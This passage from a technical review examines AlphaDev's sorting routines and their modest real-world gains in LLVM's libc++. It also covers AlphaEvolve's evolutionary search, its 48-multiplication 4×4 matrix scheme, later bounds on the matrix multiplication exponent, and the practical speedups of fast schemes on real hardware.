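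An even shorter test is enough for ordinary sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps, because a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every other list. This rule does not always hold for machine code, where the comparison and the moves are separate instructions. The researchers give a 26-instruction program that sorts every four-item list of zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. For six to eight items, they limited the search to programs for which the rule holds. A modified version of AlphaDev then saved three instructions for six items, two for seven and one for eight.

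### The redundant copy in the three-item routine

The best human routine for three items uses three compare-and-swap steps. Each takes four instructions, and loading and storing the items takes six more, for a total of 18. The table follows a version of this routine in Justine Tunney's *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (2023), with the registers renamed P, Q, R and S. The last two columns show the contents of the four registers for two example lists.

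| Instructions | Action | List 5, 3, 4 | List 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Load the items into P, Q and R | 5, 3, 4, – | 1, 3, 2, – |
| 4–7 | Put the smaller of Q and R into S and the larger into R | 5, 3, 4, 3 | 1, 3, 3, 2 |
| 8–11 | Put the smaller of P and R into Q and the larger into R | 5, 4, 5, 3 | 1, 1, 3, 2 |
| 12 | Copy Q into P | 4, 4, 5, 3 | 1, 1, 3, 2 |
| 13–15 | Compare Q with S. If Q is smaller, copy S into Q; otherwise copy S into P | 3, 4, 5, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 2 |
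| 16–18 | Store P, Q and R | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |

Instruction 12 is unnecessary. If P and Q already hold the same number, as in the second example, the copy changes nothing. If they differ, Q must hold the larger of the second and third items, and S the smaller. Q is then at least as large as S, so the next step copies S into P and overwrites the value instruction 12 put there. In the first example, P goes from 5 to 4 to 3, and without instruction 12 it would go straight from 5 to 3.

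Mankowitz and colleagues call this saving the AlphaDev swap move. AlphaDev found it by building a 17-instruction program from scratch, rather than by trimming the human routine. An ordinary compiler would miss the saving. Ullrich and Hack (2024) point out in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* that finding it requires reasoning about which values can be larger than others, which the usual methods for removing copies do not do. AlphaDev also found a similar saving, the copy move, in part of the eight-item network.

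### Results for three to five items

The researchers trained AlphaDev on fixed routines, which sort lists of exactly one length, and variable routines, which sort lists of any length up to a maximum. For the variable routines, AlphaDev searched once for short programs and once for fast ones, so a variable routine's instruction count and time in the table can belong to different programs. The times are processor clock cycles for a batch of 10,000 random lists.

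| Routine | Instructions, human | Instructions, AlphaDev | Cycles, human | Cycles, AlphaDev | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 items | 18 | 17 | | | |
| Exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 | | | |
| Exactly 5 items | 46 | 42 | | | |
| Up to 3 items | 33 | 21 | 246,040 | 236,498 | 1.04× |
| Up to 4 items | 66 | 37 | 294,963 | 279,339 | 1.06× |
| Up to 5 items | 115 | 63 | 331,198 | 312,079 | 1.06× |

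Among the fixed routines, AlphaDev improved on the human version for three and five items but only matched it for four, where the human routine was already as short as possible. Ullrich and Hack later proved this by exhaustive search, showing that a program limited to copies, comparisons and conditional moves needs at least 20 instructions to sort four items, besides the eight loads and stores.

The variable routines became much shorter but only slightly faster. In the researchers' tests, the correlation between length and running time was at least 0.98 for programs without branches. For programs with branches that sort up to four items, it was about zero. For those that sort up to five, it was −0.68, so longer programs tended to be faster. AlphaDev therefore had to optimize measured time directly.

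The human-written routine for sorting up to four items checks the length of the list and then calls a separate routine for two, three or four items. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three whenever there are more than two. If there is a fourth, it then calls a simplified routine that only has to insert that item in the right position.

AlphaDev also produced a routine for reading VarInts, a format in Google's Protocol Buffers that stores small numbers in fewer bytes. For single values, the routine was about three times as fast as the existing open-source one, partly because it avoids branches. On a programming-contest problem, AlphaDev's program had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution, but ran 1.13 times as fast because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. DeepMind's announcement of AlphaDev also reported that a new hashing routine, added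 to Google's Abseil library, was 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. Hashing turns data into short codes for quick lookup. The scientific paper contains no measurements of this routine and mentions hashing only as a possible use.

### What entered the C++ library

LLVM is a widely used collection of compilers and programming tools. Its C++ standard library, libc++, contains a general sorting function called std::sort. In January 2022, more than a year before the paper appeared, DeepMind offered the library C++ versions of its routines for sorting three, four and five items. In *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, Gelmi (2022) describes them as the product of reinforcement learning. In the review thread of the same name, the maintainer Dionne (2022) called the change "a no-brainer" after its developers restricted it to cases known to benefit. The change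 entered the library on 8 April 2022.

As of August 2026, LLVM's source code still uses the swap move once in the three-item routine and three times in the five-item routine. In the five-item routine, this reduces the human version's 46 instructions to 43. AlphaDev also found a version with 42, but the 43-instruction one gave faster C++ code. The four-item routine is an ordinary sorting network of five compare-and-swap steps, with no saving from AlphaDev. The library uses these three routines only to sort built-in number types in ascending or descending order. It still runs the older code for text and other data.

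### From 70% to 1.7%

Mankowitz and colleagues report reductions in running time of up to 70% for lists of five items and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000, equivalent to speedups of up to about 3.3× and about 1.02×. The next table gives the library's own benchmark for 32-bit integers on an Intel Skylake processor. The times must be per item, because 61 nanoseconds is too short to sort 262,144 numbers.

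| Items in the list | Old code (ns) | New code (ns) | Saved (ns) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.86 | 2.18 | 2.68 | 2.23× |
| 4 | 5.43 | 1.96 | 3.47 | 2.77× |
| 5 | 6.79 | 1.98 | 4.81 | 3.43× |
| 16 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 1.11× |
| 256 | 25.8 | 24.7 | 1.1 | 1.04× |
| 1,024 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 0.9 | 1.03× |
| 16,384 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 0.9 | 1.02× |
| 262,144 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 0.6 | 1.01× |

For lists of 16 or more items, the new code saves about one nanosecond per item. Each doubling of the list adds another round of splitting, which goes through all the items and takes about 3.6 nanoseconds per item. AlphaDev's routines do not speed up the splitting, so their share of the total time shrinks as lists get longer, consistent with Amdahl's law.

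The sharp drop between 5 and 16 items has another cause. According to *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022), the library uses insertion sort, a simple method, for pieces of up to 30 items, depending on the data type. Many of the pieces in a long sort therefore never reach the routines for three to five items.

The 1.7% is also only one of nine results for lists of 262,144 items, one for each combination of three processors and three number types. It matches the result for 32-bit integers on an ARM processor. The largest improvement was 2.8% less time, for 64-bit integers on an AMD processor. Sorting floating-point numbers on the Intel processor took 1.2% longer.

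AI training barely depends on std::sort. Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication, which runs on GPUs and TPUs, while std::sort runs on CPUs. Even if sorting took up 1% of a training run, reducing its time by 1.7% would shorten the run by only 0.017%.

### How much of the gain came from avoiding branches

The 70% figure depends heavily on the baseline. Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev's instruction counts for the fixed routines with those of branch-free human code, but the library's old routines had many branches. The routine for four items, for example, sorted the first three and then moved the fourth into place with up to three nested "if" statements. Processors often mispredict such branches when the numbers are random.

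Mankowitz and colleagues credit the library gain to both branch-free code and the swap move, but their results suggest that the swap move contributed little. The new four-item routine doesn't use the swap move, yet it took 57% to 75% less time than the old routine across the nine combinations of processor and number type. A programmer could have written that routine without AlphaDev. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) had already shown that quicksort, a common method that sorts by repeated splitting, runs significantly faster when branch-free sorting networks sort its short pieces.

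Ullrich and Hack measured the difference for routines that sort three items. They timed several of these alone on random lists, and then as part of quicksort on lists of up to 20,000 items.

| Three-item routine | Alone (ms) | Within quicksort (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, with branches | 27.7 | 829 |
| Hand-written, branch-free | 6.6 | 778 |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 | 787 |
| Ullrich and Hack's fastest | 5.8 | 759 |
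| Ullrich and Hack's slowest | 10.9 | 982 |

Avoiding branches made the hand-written routine about four times as fast, and AlphaDev's version was no faster than this branchless routine. AlphaDev therefore helped libc++ mainly by prompting someone to replace code that had not changed in over a decade.

The largest gains were also for list lengths that may matter little in practice. During the review, O'Dwyer (2022) wrote that "we don't really care" about the library's speed on lists of four or fewer items. Other improvements speed up the sorting of long lists more. In *Modify std::sort* (2022), the contributor nilayvaish proposed a new way of splitting lists of numbers and reported up to 50% better performance. Tunney found that a simple quicksort ran about 7% faster without the short routines, at 275 megabytes per second instead of 255. Google's vqsort, which processes several numbers with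 each instruction, reached 1,155 megabytes per second on the same computer.

Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025), in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's*, report a larger speedup of 1.5× from AlphaDev's routines. However, their baseline was classical quicksort on already sorted lists, which leaves much more room for improvement than a tuned library does.

### Shorter and faster routines

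Mankowitz and colleagues also stated that no program that sorts three items can have fewer than 17 instructions. They based this on a search through roughly 10³² programs, which took more than three days even with shortcuts. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, published two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop to repeat some of them. The other has 15 instructions and no branches. It turns the results of three comparisons into a number and uses a small table to look up where each item belongs.

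Both programs use instructions outside the set that Ullrich and Hack presume DeepMind's search covered. Ullrich and Hack confirmed that 17 is the minimum for programs that use only copies, comparisons and conditional moves. The original statement is therefore correct for that set, but not for the processor's full instruction set.

Neri's second objection is that AlphaDev's 17-instruction program is slower than a plain C++ routine that compiles to 18 instructions. The C++ routine ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast, depending on the processor and compiler. When Ullrich and Hack tested the best of Neri's routines, it was slightly slower than AlphaDev's on its own (7.1 milliseconds against 6.7) but slightly faster within quicksort. Instruction counts can't predict such small differences, because Ullrich and Hack's fastest and slowest routines have the same number of instructions, though the slowest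 takes nearly twice as long.

These two routines come from a complete list of the 5,602 shortest programs for sorting three items, which Ullrich and Hack produced without a neural network. Their search tracks what each unfinished program does to every order of the items. If two programs leave the registers in the same state for every order, the search keeps only one. It drops a program that has lost one of the items, or that can no longer sort some order within the remaining instructions. The fastest version also drops programs that have made less progress than the best ones, measured by how many different orders remain. This last rule can discard some of the shortest programs.

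| Items | Ullrich and Hack, on a notebook computer | AlphaDev, on TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.097 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | about 1,050 minutes |

The faster search also found faster routines. For five items, its best routine took 14.8 milliseconds in Ullrich and Hack's test, compared with 16.2 for AlphaDev's. As with flip graphs, a method designed for one kind of problem beat a general learning system while using far less hardware. Ullrich and Hack also tried general-purpose methods (constraint solvers, planning programs and an existing random search), but none produced a correct routine for four items.

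The starting point also matters. DeepMind adapted an existing superoptimizer that makes random changes to a program. It never found the shortest fixed routines when it started from nothing, but when it started from a good human routine, it matched AlphaDev's instruction counts for three, four and five items with less computation. Soon after the paper appeared, reports circulated that GPT-4 had found the swap move when prompted. They fit this pattern if the model was shown the existing code, because spotting one unnecessary copy in a short program is much easier than writing the whole program.

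AlphaDev's advantage is clearer for the variable routines, which need branches. Even when DeepMind's random search started from a good human program, it found slower routines than AlphaDev for all three maximum lengths. The random search tried up to 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev needed at most 12 million. Ullrich and Hack's search covers only branch-free programs, so it does not test whether a specialized method could match AlphaDev on the variable routines too.

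## AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme and the exponent of matrix multiplication

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each needed a game designed for one kind of problem and a neural network trained to play it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, instead starts from an ordinary program and has language models rewrite it. It can work on any problem whose answers a computer can score. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used it on matrix multiplication, more than 50 other mathematical problems and software that runs in Google's data centres. Their best-known result is a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than two rounds of Strassen's method require.

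### The evolutionary loop

The user supplies a working program and an evaluator. Comments in the program mark the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed. The marked code can be very simple at first, such as a function that returns a constant. The evaluator runs the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps, with many copies working at once:

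1. It draws a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, general instructions and any background the user has added, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage of existing code and its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program.
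5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro wrote the edits. Flash was faster and produced many proposals, while Pro occasionally contributed better ones. A full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing, so the evaluator works in stages and runs the harder tests only on programs that do well on the easier ones. The database keeps good programs of different kinds to prevent the search from narrowing to one design.

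Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results even when they cared about only one. They tentatively suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to be built differently, and so give the language models more varied examples.

An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, used a similar loop but changed only a single Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of replies from a language model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines across a whole file, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of replies.

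### Evolving the optimizer

A scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications has 2,304 weights, because each multiplication has three lists of 16 weights. AlphaEvolve used language models to revise the program that searches for these weights, rather than to write them directly.

The starting program used gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The program started with random weights, measured how far the sum of the rank-one tensors was from the matrix multiplication tensor, and repeatedly adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The evaluator ran each new version on several matrix sizes from several random starting points. The score combined the lowest multiplication count with the share of starting points that reached it. A version could therefore score higher by reaching the same count from more starting points, so the search could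 make progress even without finding a lower count.

In one program that evolved over 15 rounds of edits, the language models added random noise to the weights and to the adjustments, so that the search could escape dead ends. They also added a penalty for large weights and another for weights far from a whole number or a half. The second penalty grew stronger during the run, pushing the weights towards values that an exact scheme could use.

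The evaluator then rounded every weight to the nearest whole number or half, so a computer can check a 4 × 4 scheme exactly by adding up the terms in each of the tensor's 4,096 cells. Anyone can repeat this check without knowing how AlphaEvolve found the scheme, and the result doesn't depend on whether the language models explained their edits correctly.

The researchers tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time and repeating the search three times in each case. In separate tests, they always gave the models the original program instead of earlier improvements, left out the background information, or used only a small language model. In others, they turned off the feature that lets a model rewrite the prompt's instructions, or allowed changes only to the formula that measures the error. Each version did worse than the complete system. The results combine all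 matrix sizes into one score, so they do not show how many multiplications each part saved. The tests also do not compare AlphaEvolve with a specialized method such as the flip-graph search.

AlphaEvolve also evolved search programs for many of the other mathematical problems. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution found so far. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution for about 75% of the problems and improved on it for about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

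### Fourteen lower multiplication counts

AlphaEvolve reduced the multiplication count for 14 matrix sizes.

| Matrices | Schoolbook method | Previous record | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 4 by 4 × 5 | 40 | 33 | 32 |
| 2 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 56 | 46 | 45 |
| 2 × 4 by 4 × 8 | 64 | 52 | 51 |
| 2 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 60 | 48 | 47 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 6 | 72 | 56 | 54 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 84 | 66 | 63 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 8 | 96 | 75 | 74 |
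| 3 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 90 | 70 | 68 |
| 3 × 5 by 5 × 7 | 105 | 82 | 80 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 64 | 49 | 48 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | 80 | 62 | 61 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 112 | 87 | 85 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 8 | 128 | 98 | 96 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 120 | 93 | 90 |

The record for 4 × 4 by 4 × 8 matrices follows from the one for 4 × 4 matrices, because the larger task is two 4 × 4 products side by side. For 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the existing records of 23 and 93 multiplications.

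### Was it the first improvement in 56 years?

Novikov and colleagues describe the 4 × 4 scheme as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in 56 years for complex numbers. Critics soon pointed out that Winograd had published a 48-multiplication method in 1968, a year before Strassen's paper, and that Abraham Waksman had reduced the count to 46 in 1970.

Winograd's method takes the numbers in pairs. To multiply a row (a₁, a₂) by a column (b₁, b₂), it computes (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁), which equals a₁a₂ + a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ + b₂b₁. Subtracting a₁a₂ and b₂b₁ leaves the answer, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. For the row (3, 5) and the column (2, 4), this gives 7 × 7 − 15 − 8 = 26, the same as 3 × 2 + 5 × 4.

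On its own, this takes three multiplications instead of two. But a₁a₂ depends only on the row and b₂b₁ only on the column, so the method can compute each once and reuse it. Each of the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 product then takes two new multiplications, one per pair, or 32 in all. The reused products add two multiplications for each of the four rows and two for each of the four columns, bringing the total to 48.

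The method relies on b₂a₂ equalling a₂b₂, which holds for numbers but generally not for matrices, so the entries can't be blocks. Waksman's method has the same limitation. Strassen's scheme and AlphaEvolve's always keep the a's on the left, so both can multiply large matrices block by block. Novikov and colleagues mention the older methods in a footnote and exclude them for this reason. The exclusion is fair because, for large matrices, only schemes that work on blocks reduce the number of multiplications at every level of recursion.

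A stronger challenge to AlphaEvolve's priority is a scheme that Kaporin presented in 2024 for complex 4 × 4 matrices, which also uses 48 multiplications and works on blocks. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) proved in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* that no change of basis can turn Kaporin's scheme into one for real numbers. Mathematicians discovered within weeks that AlphaEvolve's scheme can be converted. AlphaEvolve was therefore probably not the first to reach 48, but its scheme was the first with 48 multiplications that led to a version for real numbers.

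### From complex numbers to ordinary ones

In its original form, the scheme has no practical use for matrices of real numbers. Some of its weights contain the square root of −1, so its products involve complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. The 48 products could therefore require up to 144 real multiplications, more than twice as many as the schoolbook method uses.

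In June 2025 the mathematicians Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's scheme by changing the basis. If X, Y and Z are invertible matrices, then (XAY⁻¹)(YBZ⁻¹) = X(AB)Z⁻¹, because Y⁻¹ and Y cancel. A scheme can therefore multiply the two transformed matrices, and undoing X and Z gives AB. This changes the weights but not the number of multiplications, as with AlphaTensor's changes of basis. They used the scheme's symmetries to guess a transformation that leaves only fractions, and did the same for the 63-multiplication scheme for 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 matrices. All 14 records now hold for ordinary numbers.

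Moran and colleagues replaced the guesswork with a procedure that either finds such a transformation or proves that none exists. They also proved that no version of AlphaEvolve's 4 × 4 scheme uses only whole numbers, so AlphaTensor, which used only whole-number weights, probably could not have found it.

Changing the basis can also reduce rounding errors. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) searches the equivalent schemes for one that amplifies errors less. If the size of a matrix is measured by the sum of its squared entries, the error bound grows as n^2.335, compared with n^2.628 for the June 2025 version and n^2.772 for Strassen's scheme. If size is measured by the largest entry, Strassen's bound is still slightly better, at n^3.585 against n^3.605. In tests on random matrices, the new version was more accurate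 than the earlier fast schemes.

The first rational scheme needed 315 additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants besides its 48 products. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 204, but the best comparable version of two-round Strassen needs only 156. On single numbers, AlphaEvolve's scheme thus uses one fewer multiplication than two-round Strassen but 48 more of the other operations. On m × m blocks, the saved product is worth about 2m³ operations and the extra ones add 48m², so the new scheme needs fewer operations in total once blocks have 25 or more rows.

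Applied repeatedly to smaller blocks, the 48-multiplication scheme takes about n^2.7925 operations, compared with n^2.8074 for Strassen's. But if both methods continue down to single numbers, the new scheme's extra additions recur at every level, and it needs fewer operations than Strassen's only for matrices with more than about 24 million rows. Victor Pan had already reached a lower exponent, 2.7734, by the early 1980s with a scheme of usable size, for matrices with 44 rows.

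Nobody has found a scheme that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary or complex numbers with 47 multiplications. In November 2026, the University of Lille's online catalogue of schemes still listed 48 as the record in its *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* for this size. Epoch AI lists 47 as an open problem in *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* and considers it unlikely that 48 is the minimum.

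### The August 2026 bound on ω

AlphaEvolve also helped lower the upper bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication in the limit of large matrices. For 40 years, every improvement in this bound had come from the laser method. The method starts from many copies of a tensor that takes few multiplications to compute but does not itself describe a matrix product. It then discards parts of the combined tensor until the rest separates into independent matrix products. If R multiplications are enough to compute K independent products of N × N matrices, then K × N^ω is at most R. The bound on ω therefore improves if more or larger products remain.

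Researchers have to decide how much of each part to keep. In 2025 Alman and colleagues expressed this choice as an optimization problem, in which every valid set of proportions proves an upper bound on ω. Their best solution gave a bound of 2.371339. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered this to 2.371177.

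People designed the first part of the improvement. Alman and colleagues had split the tensor over three levels, which required about 25,000 adjustable numbers. A fourth level can give a better bound but requires about 7 million. Dupont and colleagues reorganized the calculation so that a GPU could do much of it in parallel, and replaced the earlier optimization software with gradient descent. They kept the proportions valid during the search by using a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. These changes lowered the bound by about 0.000097.

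AlphaEvolve then rewrote the optimization program. Each new version ran for about five hours on one GPU, starting from the best solution the previous version had found. This lowered the bound by another 0.000065, which was about 40% of the total improvement.

Gradient descent works with rounded numbers, so a solution might appear valid only because of rounding errors. The researchers therefore converted their solution to fractions and recalculated every quantity exactly. Logarithms can't be written as exact fractions, so they replaced each one with a fraction slightly above or below it, whichever made the bound harder to prove.

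The practical effect is negligible. If the constant factors were equal, the new bound would reduce the number of operations by a factor of n^0.000162. For a million-by-million matrix, which would take up four terabytes in single precision, that is a saving of about 0.2%. Laser-method algorithms are also useless in practice because their constant factors are huge.

### From 2.371 to 9/4

In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the August record by another 0.000018, to 2.371159, with further work on the same kind of optimization problem. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. By comparison, all the work since Coppersmith and Winograd's bound of 2.3755 had changed only the third decimal place, as Li (2026) points out in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*.

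Tuning the laser method could not have led to an exponent of 9/4. According to *Multiply n x n matrices in n^{2.371338} time*, an entry in an online list of open problems, even broad generalizations of the method can't get below about 2.3078 with the tensor that all the recent records used. OpenAI's proof starts from polynomial multiplication, which takes unusually few multiplications. Multiplying a polynomial with *a* coefficients by one with *b* takes only *a* + *b* − 1 multiplications, although there are *ab* pairs of coefficients.

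Pass's explicit version of the proof approaches the exponent 9/4 by combining several polynomial products that share a factor, so that c multiplications of slightly longer polynomials give c + 2 results. Repeating this with more variables multiplies the gain and can bring the exponent as close as desired to (3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c). For c = 2 the formula gives 3, the same as the schoolbook method. For c = 10 it gives 2.367, which is below the August record, and for c = 100 it gives 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the two logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 9/4.

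*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the proof that covers every number system with division, including arithmetic modulo 2. Amanov and colleagues showed that no other combination of the same ingredients can give a lower exponent. If OpenAI's November preprint is correct that ω is exactly 9/4, no method can give a lower exponent.

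None of this speeds up a real computation. OpenAI's original 13-page proof does not construct an algorithm. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of OpenAI's October results, notes that the proof gives no matrix size at which the method would be competitive. Pass's explicit algorithm has enormous constant factors.

### What one level saves

Because programmers apply fast schemes only once or twice before switching to a standard routine, the saving from one level matters more to them than the exponent. For the 8,192 × 8,192 matrices from AlphaTensor's speed test, again cut into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, the schoolbook method multiplies 64 pairs of blocks, two rounds of Strassen multiply 49, and AlphaEvolve's scheme multiplies 48. If additions took no time, Strassen's method would be 64/49 = 1.31 times as fast as the schoolbook method and AlphaEvolve's would be 64/48 = 1.33 times as fast,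 so switching from 49 products to 48 can save at most 2% of the time.

The next table gives the estimated time for the additions in milliseconds, based on the peak rates of the V100 GPU. It uses the versions with the fewest additions, 156 for Strassen and 204 for AlphaEvolve's scheme.

| | Schoolbook | Strassen, two rounds | AlphaEvolve's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block products only | 70.2 | 53.7 | 52.6 |
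| Total, with a separate kernel for each addition | 70.2 | 62.4 | 64.0 |
| Total, with fused additions | 70.2 | 57.4 | 56.2 |
| Total on Tensor Cores, with fused additions | 8.8 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

With separate kernels for the additions, AlphaEvolve's scheme is slower than Strassen's because it saves 1.1 milliseconds on multiplication but takes 2.7 milliseconds longer on additions. Fusing the additions removes this disadvantage. One kernel reads the 16 blocks of the first matrix and writes all 48 left factors, a second does the same for the right factors, and a third reads the 48 products and writes the 16 blocks of the result. Together, the kernels move 192 blocks, regardless of how many additions they perform. Strassen's two rounds move 195 if a program treats them as a single 4 × 4 scheme.

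The last row assumes two bytes per number, which halves the memory traffic, while the multiplication time falls to an eighth. Even in this idealized estimate, AlphaEvolve's scheme saves only 5% of the time on Tensor Cores, compared with 20% in single precision.

### Measurements on an Apple chip

In *Fast matrix multiplication*, Sidebottom (2026) tested a fused version of the 48-multiplication scheme on Apple's M4 Pro. Apple's library multiplied the blocks and also served as the baseline. A planning program could combine the scheme with Strassen's and with one that multiplies a 3 × 3 matrix by a 3 × 6 matrix in 40 multiplications instead of 54. The table compares two levels of the 48-multiplication scheme with the planner's choice.

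| Rows and columns | Precision | Apple's library (s) | Two levels of 48 (s) | Speedup | Planner's choice (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,912 | single | 0.194 | 0.146 | 1.33× | 0.137 | 1.41× |
| 13,824 | single | 1.551 | 0.952 | 1.63× | 0.907 | 1.71× |
| 6,912 | double | 0.765 | 0.471 | 1.62× | 0.445 | 1.72× |
| 13,824 | double | 6.138 | 3.784 | 1.62× | 3.265 | 1.88× |

These speedups are much larger than earlier ones on NVIDIA GPUs, where Huang and colleagues reached 1.19× with two rounds of Strassen. Some of the difference comes from the baseline, a single call to Apple's library. The planner's choice in the last row uses two levels of the 40-multiplication scheme, and the saving in multiplications can make it at most (54/40)² = 1.82 times as fast. It was 1.88 times as fast because Sidebottom's program also runs several block products at once, which keeps the chip busier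 than the single call does. A better ordinary routine could gain that part of the speedup without a fast scheme.

The tests confirm that memory traffic matters more than the number of additions. Versions of the 48-multiplication scheme with 201, 284 and 315 additions and other small operations all ran at the same speed. In single precision, no fast scheme was worthwhile for matrices with fewer than about 3,000 rows. The most useful scheme was the mathematician Smirnov's 40-multiplication scheme, which predates AlphaEvolve and was part of every combination in the table.

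Sidebottom also split the block products between the chip's GPU and the matrix units of its CPU. For matrices with 13,824 rows in single precision, this was 1.8 times as fast as running the standard routine on the GPU alone. But the fast scheme used extra hardware, so the comparison doesn't show how much the scheme itself would speed up a GPU.

On random matrices, the planner's choices had 38% to 61% of the error of Apple's routine. They used the more accurate versions of the schemes, and cutting a matrix into blocks also shortens the sums in which rounding errors build up. The results are worse when a matrix contains both very large and very small numbers. For example, suppose Strassen's scheme multiplies two matrices in which a₁ and b₁ are 100 million, a₄ and b₄ are 1, and the other entries are 0. The correct value of c₄ is 1. The scheme first computes a₁ + a₄, but single precision keeps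 only about seven digits, so the 1 disappears and c₄ comes out as 0. The schoolbook method gets the right answer because it never adds these two numbers.

Rescaling the rows and columns first can often prevent this, and in Sidebottom's tests the rescaling took at most 4% of the running time. It doesn't help with every pattern of large and small numbers. IBM's mathematical library has long offered a version of Strassen's method as a separate routine, with a warning about such inputs. According to Sidebottom, no chip maker's standard routine uses a fast scheme by default.

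### Why AI training rarely uses fast schemes

In training, many AI models multiply numbers in bf16, a two-byte format with a rounding error of up to about 0.4%, or in fp8, a one-byte format with an error of about 6%. A fast scheme must add entries before multiplying, and the sums must be rounded to the same format before they enter the Tensor Cores. Combining the products then amplifies these extra errors. Sidebottom concludes that in these formats the loss of accuracy outweighs the 25% saving in multiplications. The greater accuracy measured on the Apple chip would not help, because most of the error in low-precision training comes from rounding the inputs.

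Building a fast scheme into the chip would not solve the problem. The multiplying units work on small tiles, such as 16 × 16, where the scheme's extra additions take about as much work as the multiplications it saves. The scheme has to work on blocks with hundreds of rows, so it depends on the chip's memory. Chip designers can instead speed up training by adding more multipliers or supporting narrower number formats.

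The possible gain for a whole training run is also small. If matrix products take up 80% of a run and a fast scheme makes them all 5% faster, as in the idealized estimate for Tensor Cores, Amdahl's law gives a run about 4% shorter. Replacing 49 block products with 48 would account for at most 1.6 percentage points of that.

Fast schemes are more promising for scientific computing in single or double precision, such as quantum chemistry and weather models, where the matrices can be large and accuracy matters. AlphaEvolve shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by choosing better tile sizes for ordinary matrix multiplication, not by using a fast scheme.

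## AlphaEvolve inside Google: Gemini kernels, attention, scheduling and chip design

Google trains its Gemini language models with JAX and a set of custom kernels for its TPUs. Engineers write these kernels in Pallas, an extension of JAX that lets them control details the compiler would otherwise handle. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up one of these kernels, which multiplies matrices. They had AlphaEvolve rewrite the rule that picks the kernel's tile sizes, not the kernel itself.

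### A new rule for tile sizes

The rule takes the shapes of two matrices and returns a tile shape. A tile shape that works well for one pair of matrices can work poorly for another. Suppose the first matrix has 640 rows and the rule picks tiles with 512. Two rows of tiles cover 1,024 rows, so a kernel that always processes whole tiles does 38% of its arithmetic on padding. Tiles with 128 rows fit exactly, but the kernel then has to fetch the second matrix five times instead of twice. The better choice depends on whether arithmetic or memory traffic limits the kernel, which shapes suit the TPU's multiplying unit, how much fast memory the neighbouring operations need, and which other operations the kernel includes.

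Engineers usually choose tile sizes by autotuning or with a hand-written rule. Autotuning finds good tiles for only one shape, so researchers have to stop and repeat it whenever they change the shape. A hand-written rule works for every shape, but writing a good one takes months and detailed knowledge of the chip. Novikov and colleagues wanted a similarly general rule without spending months on it.

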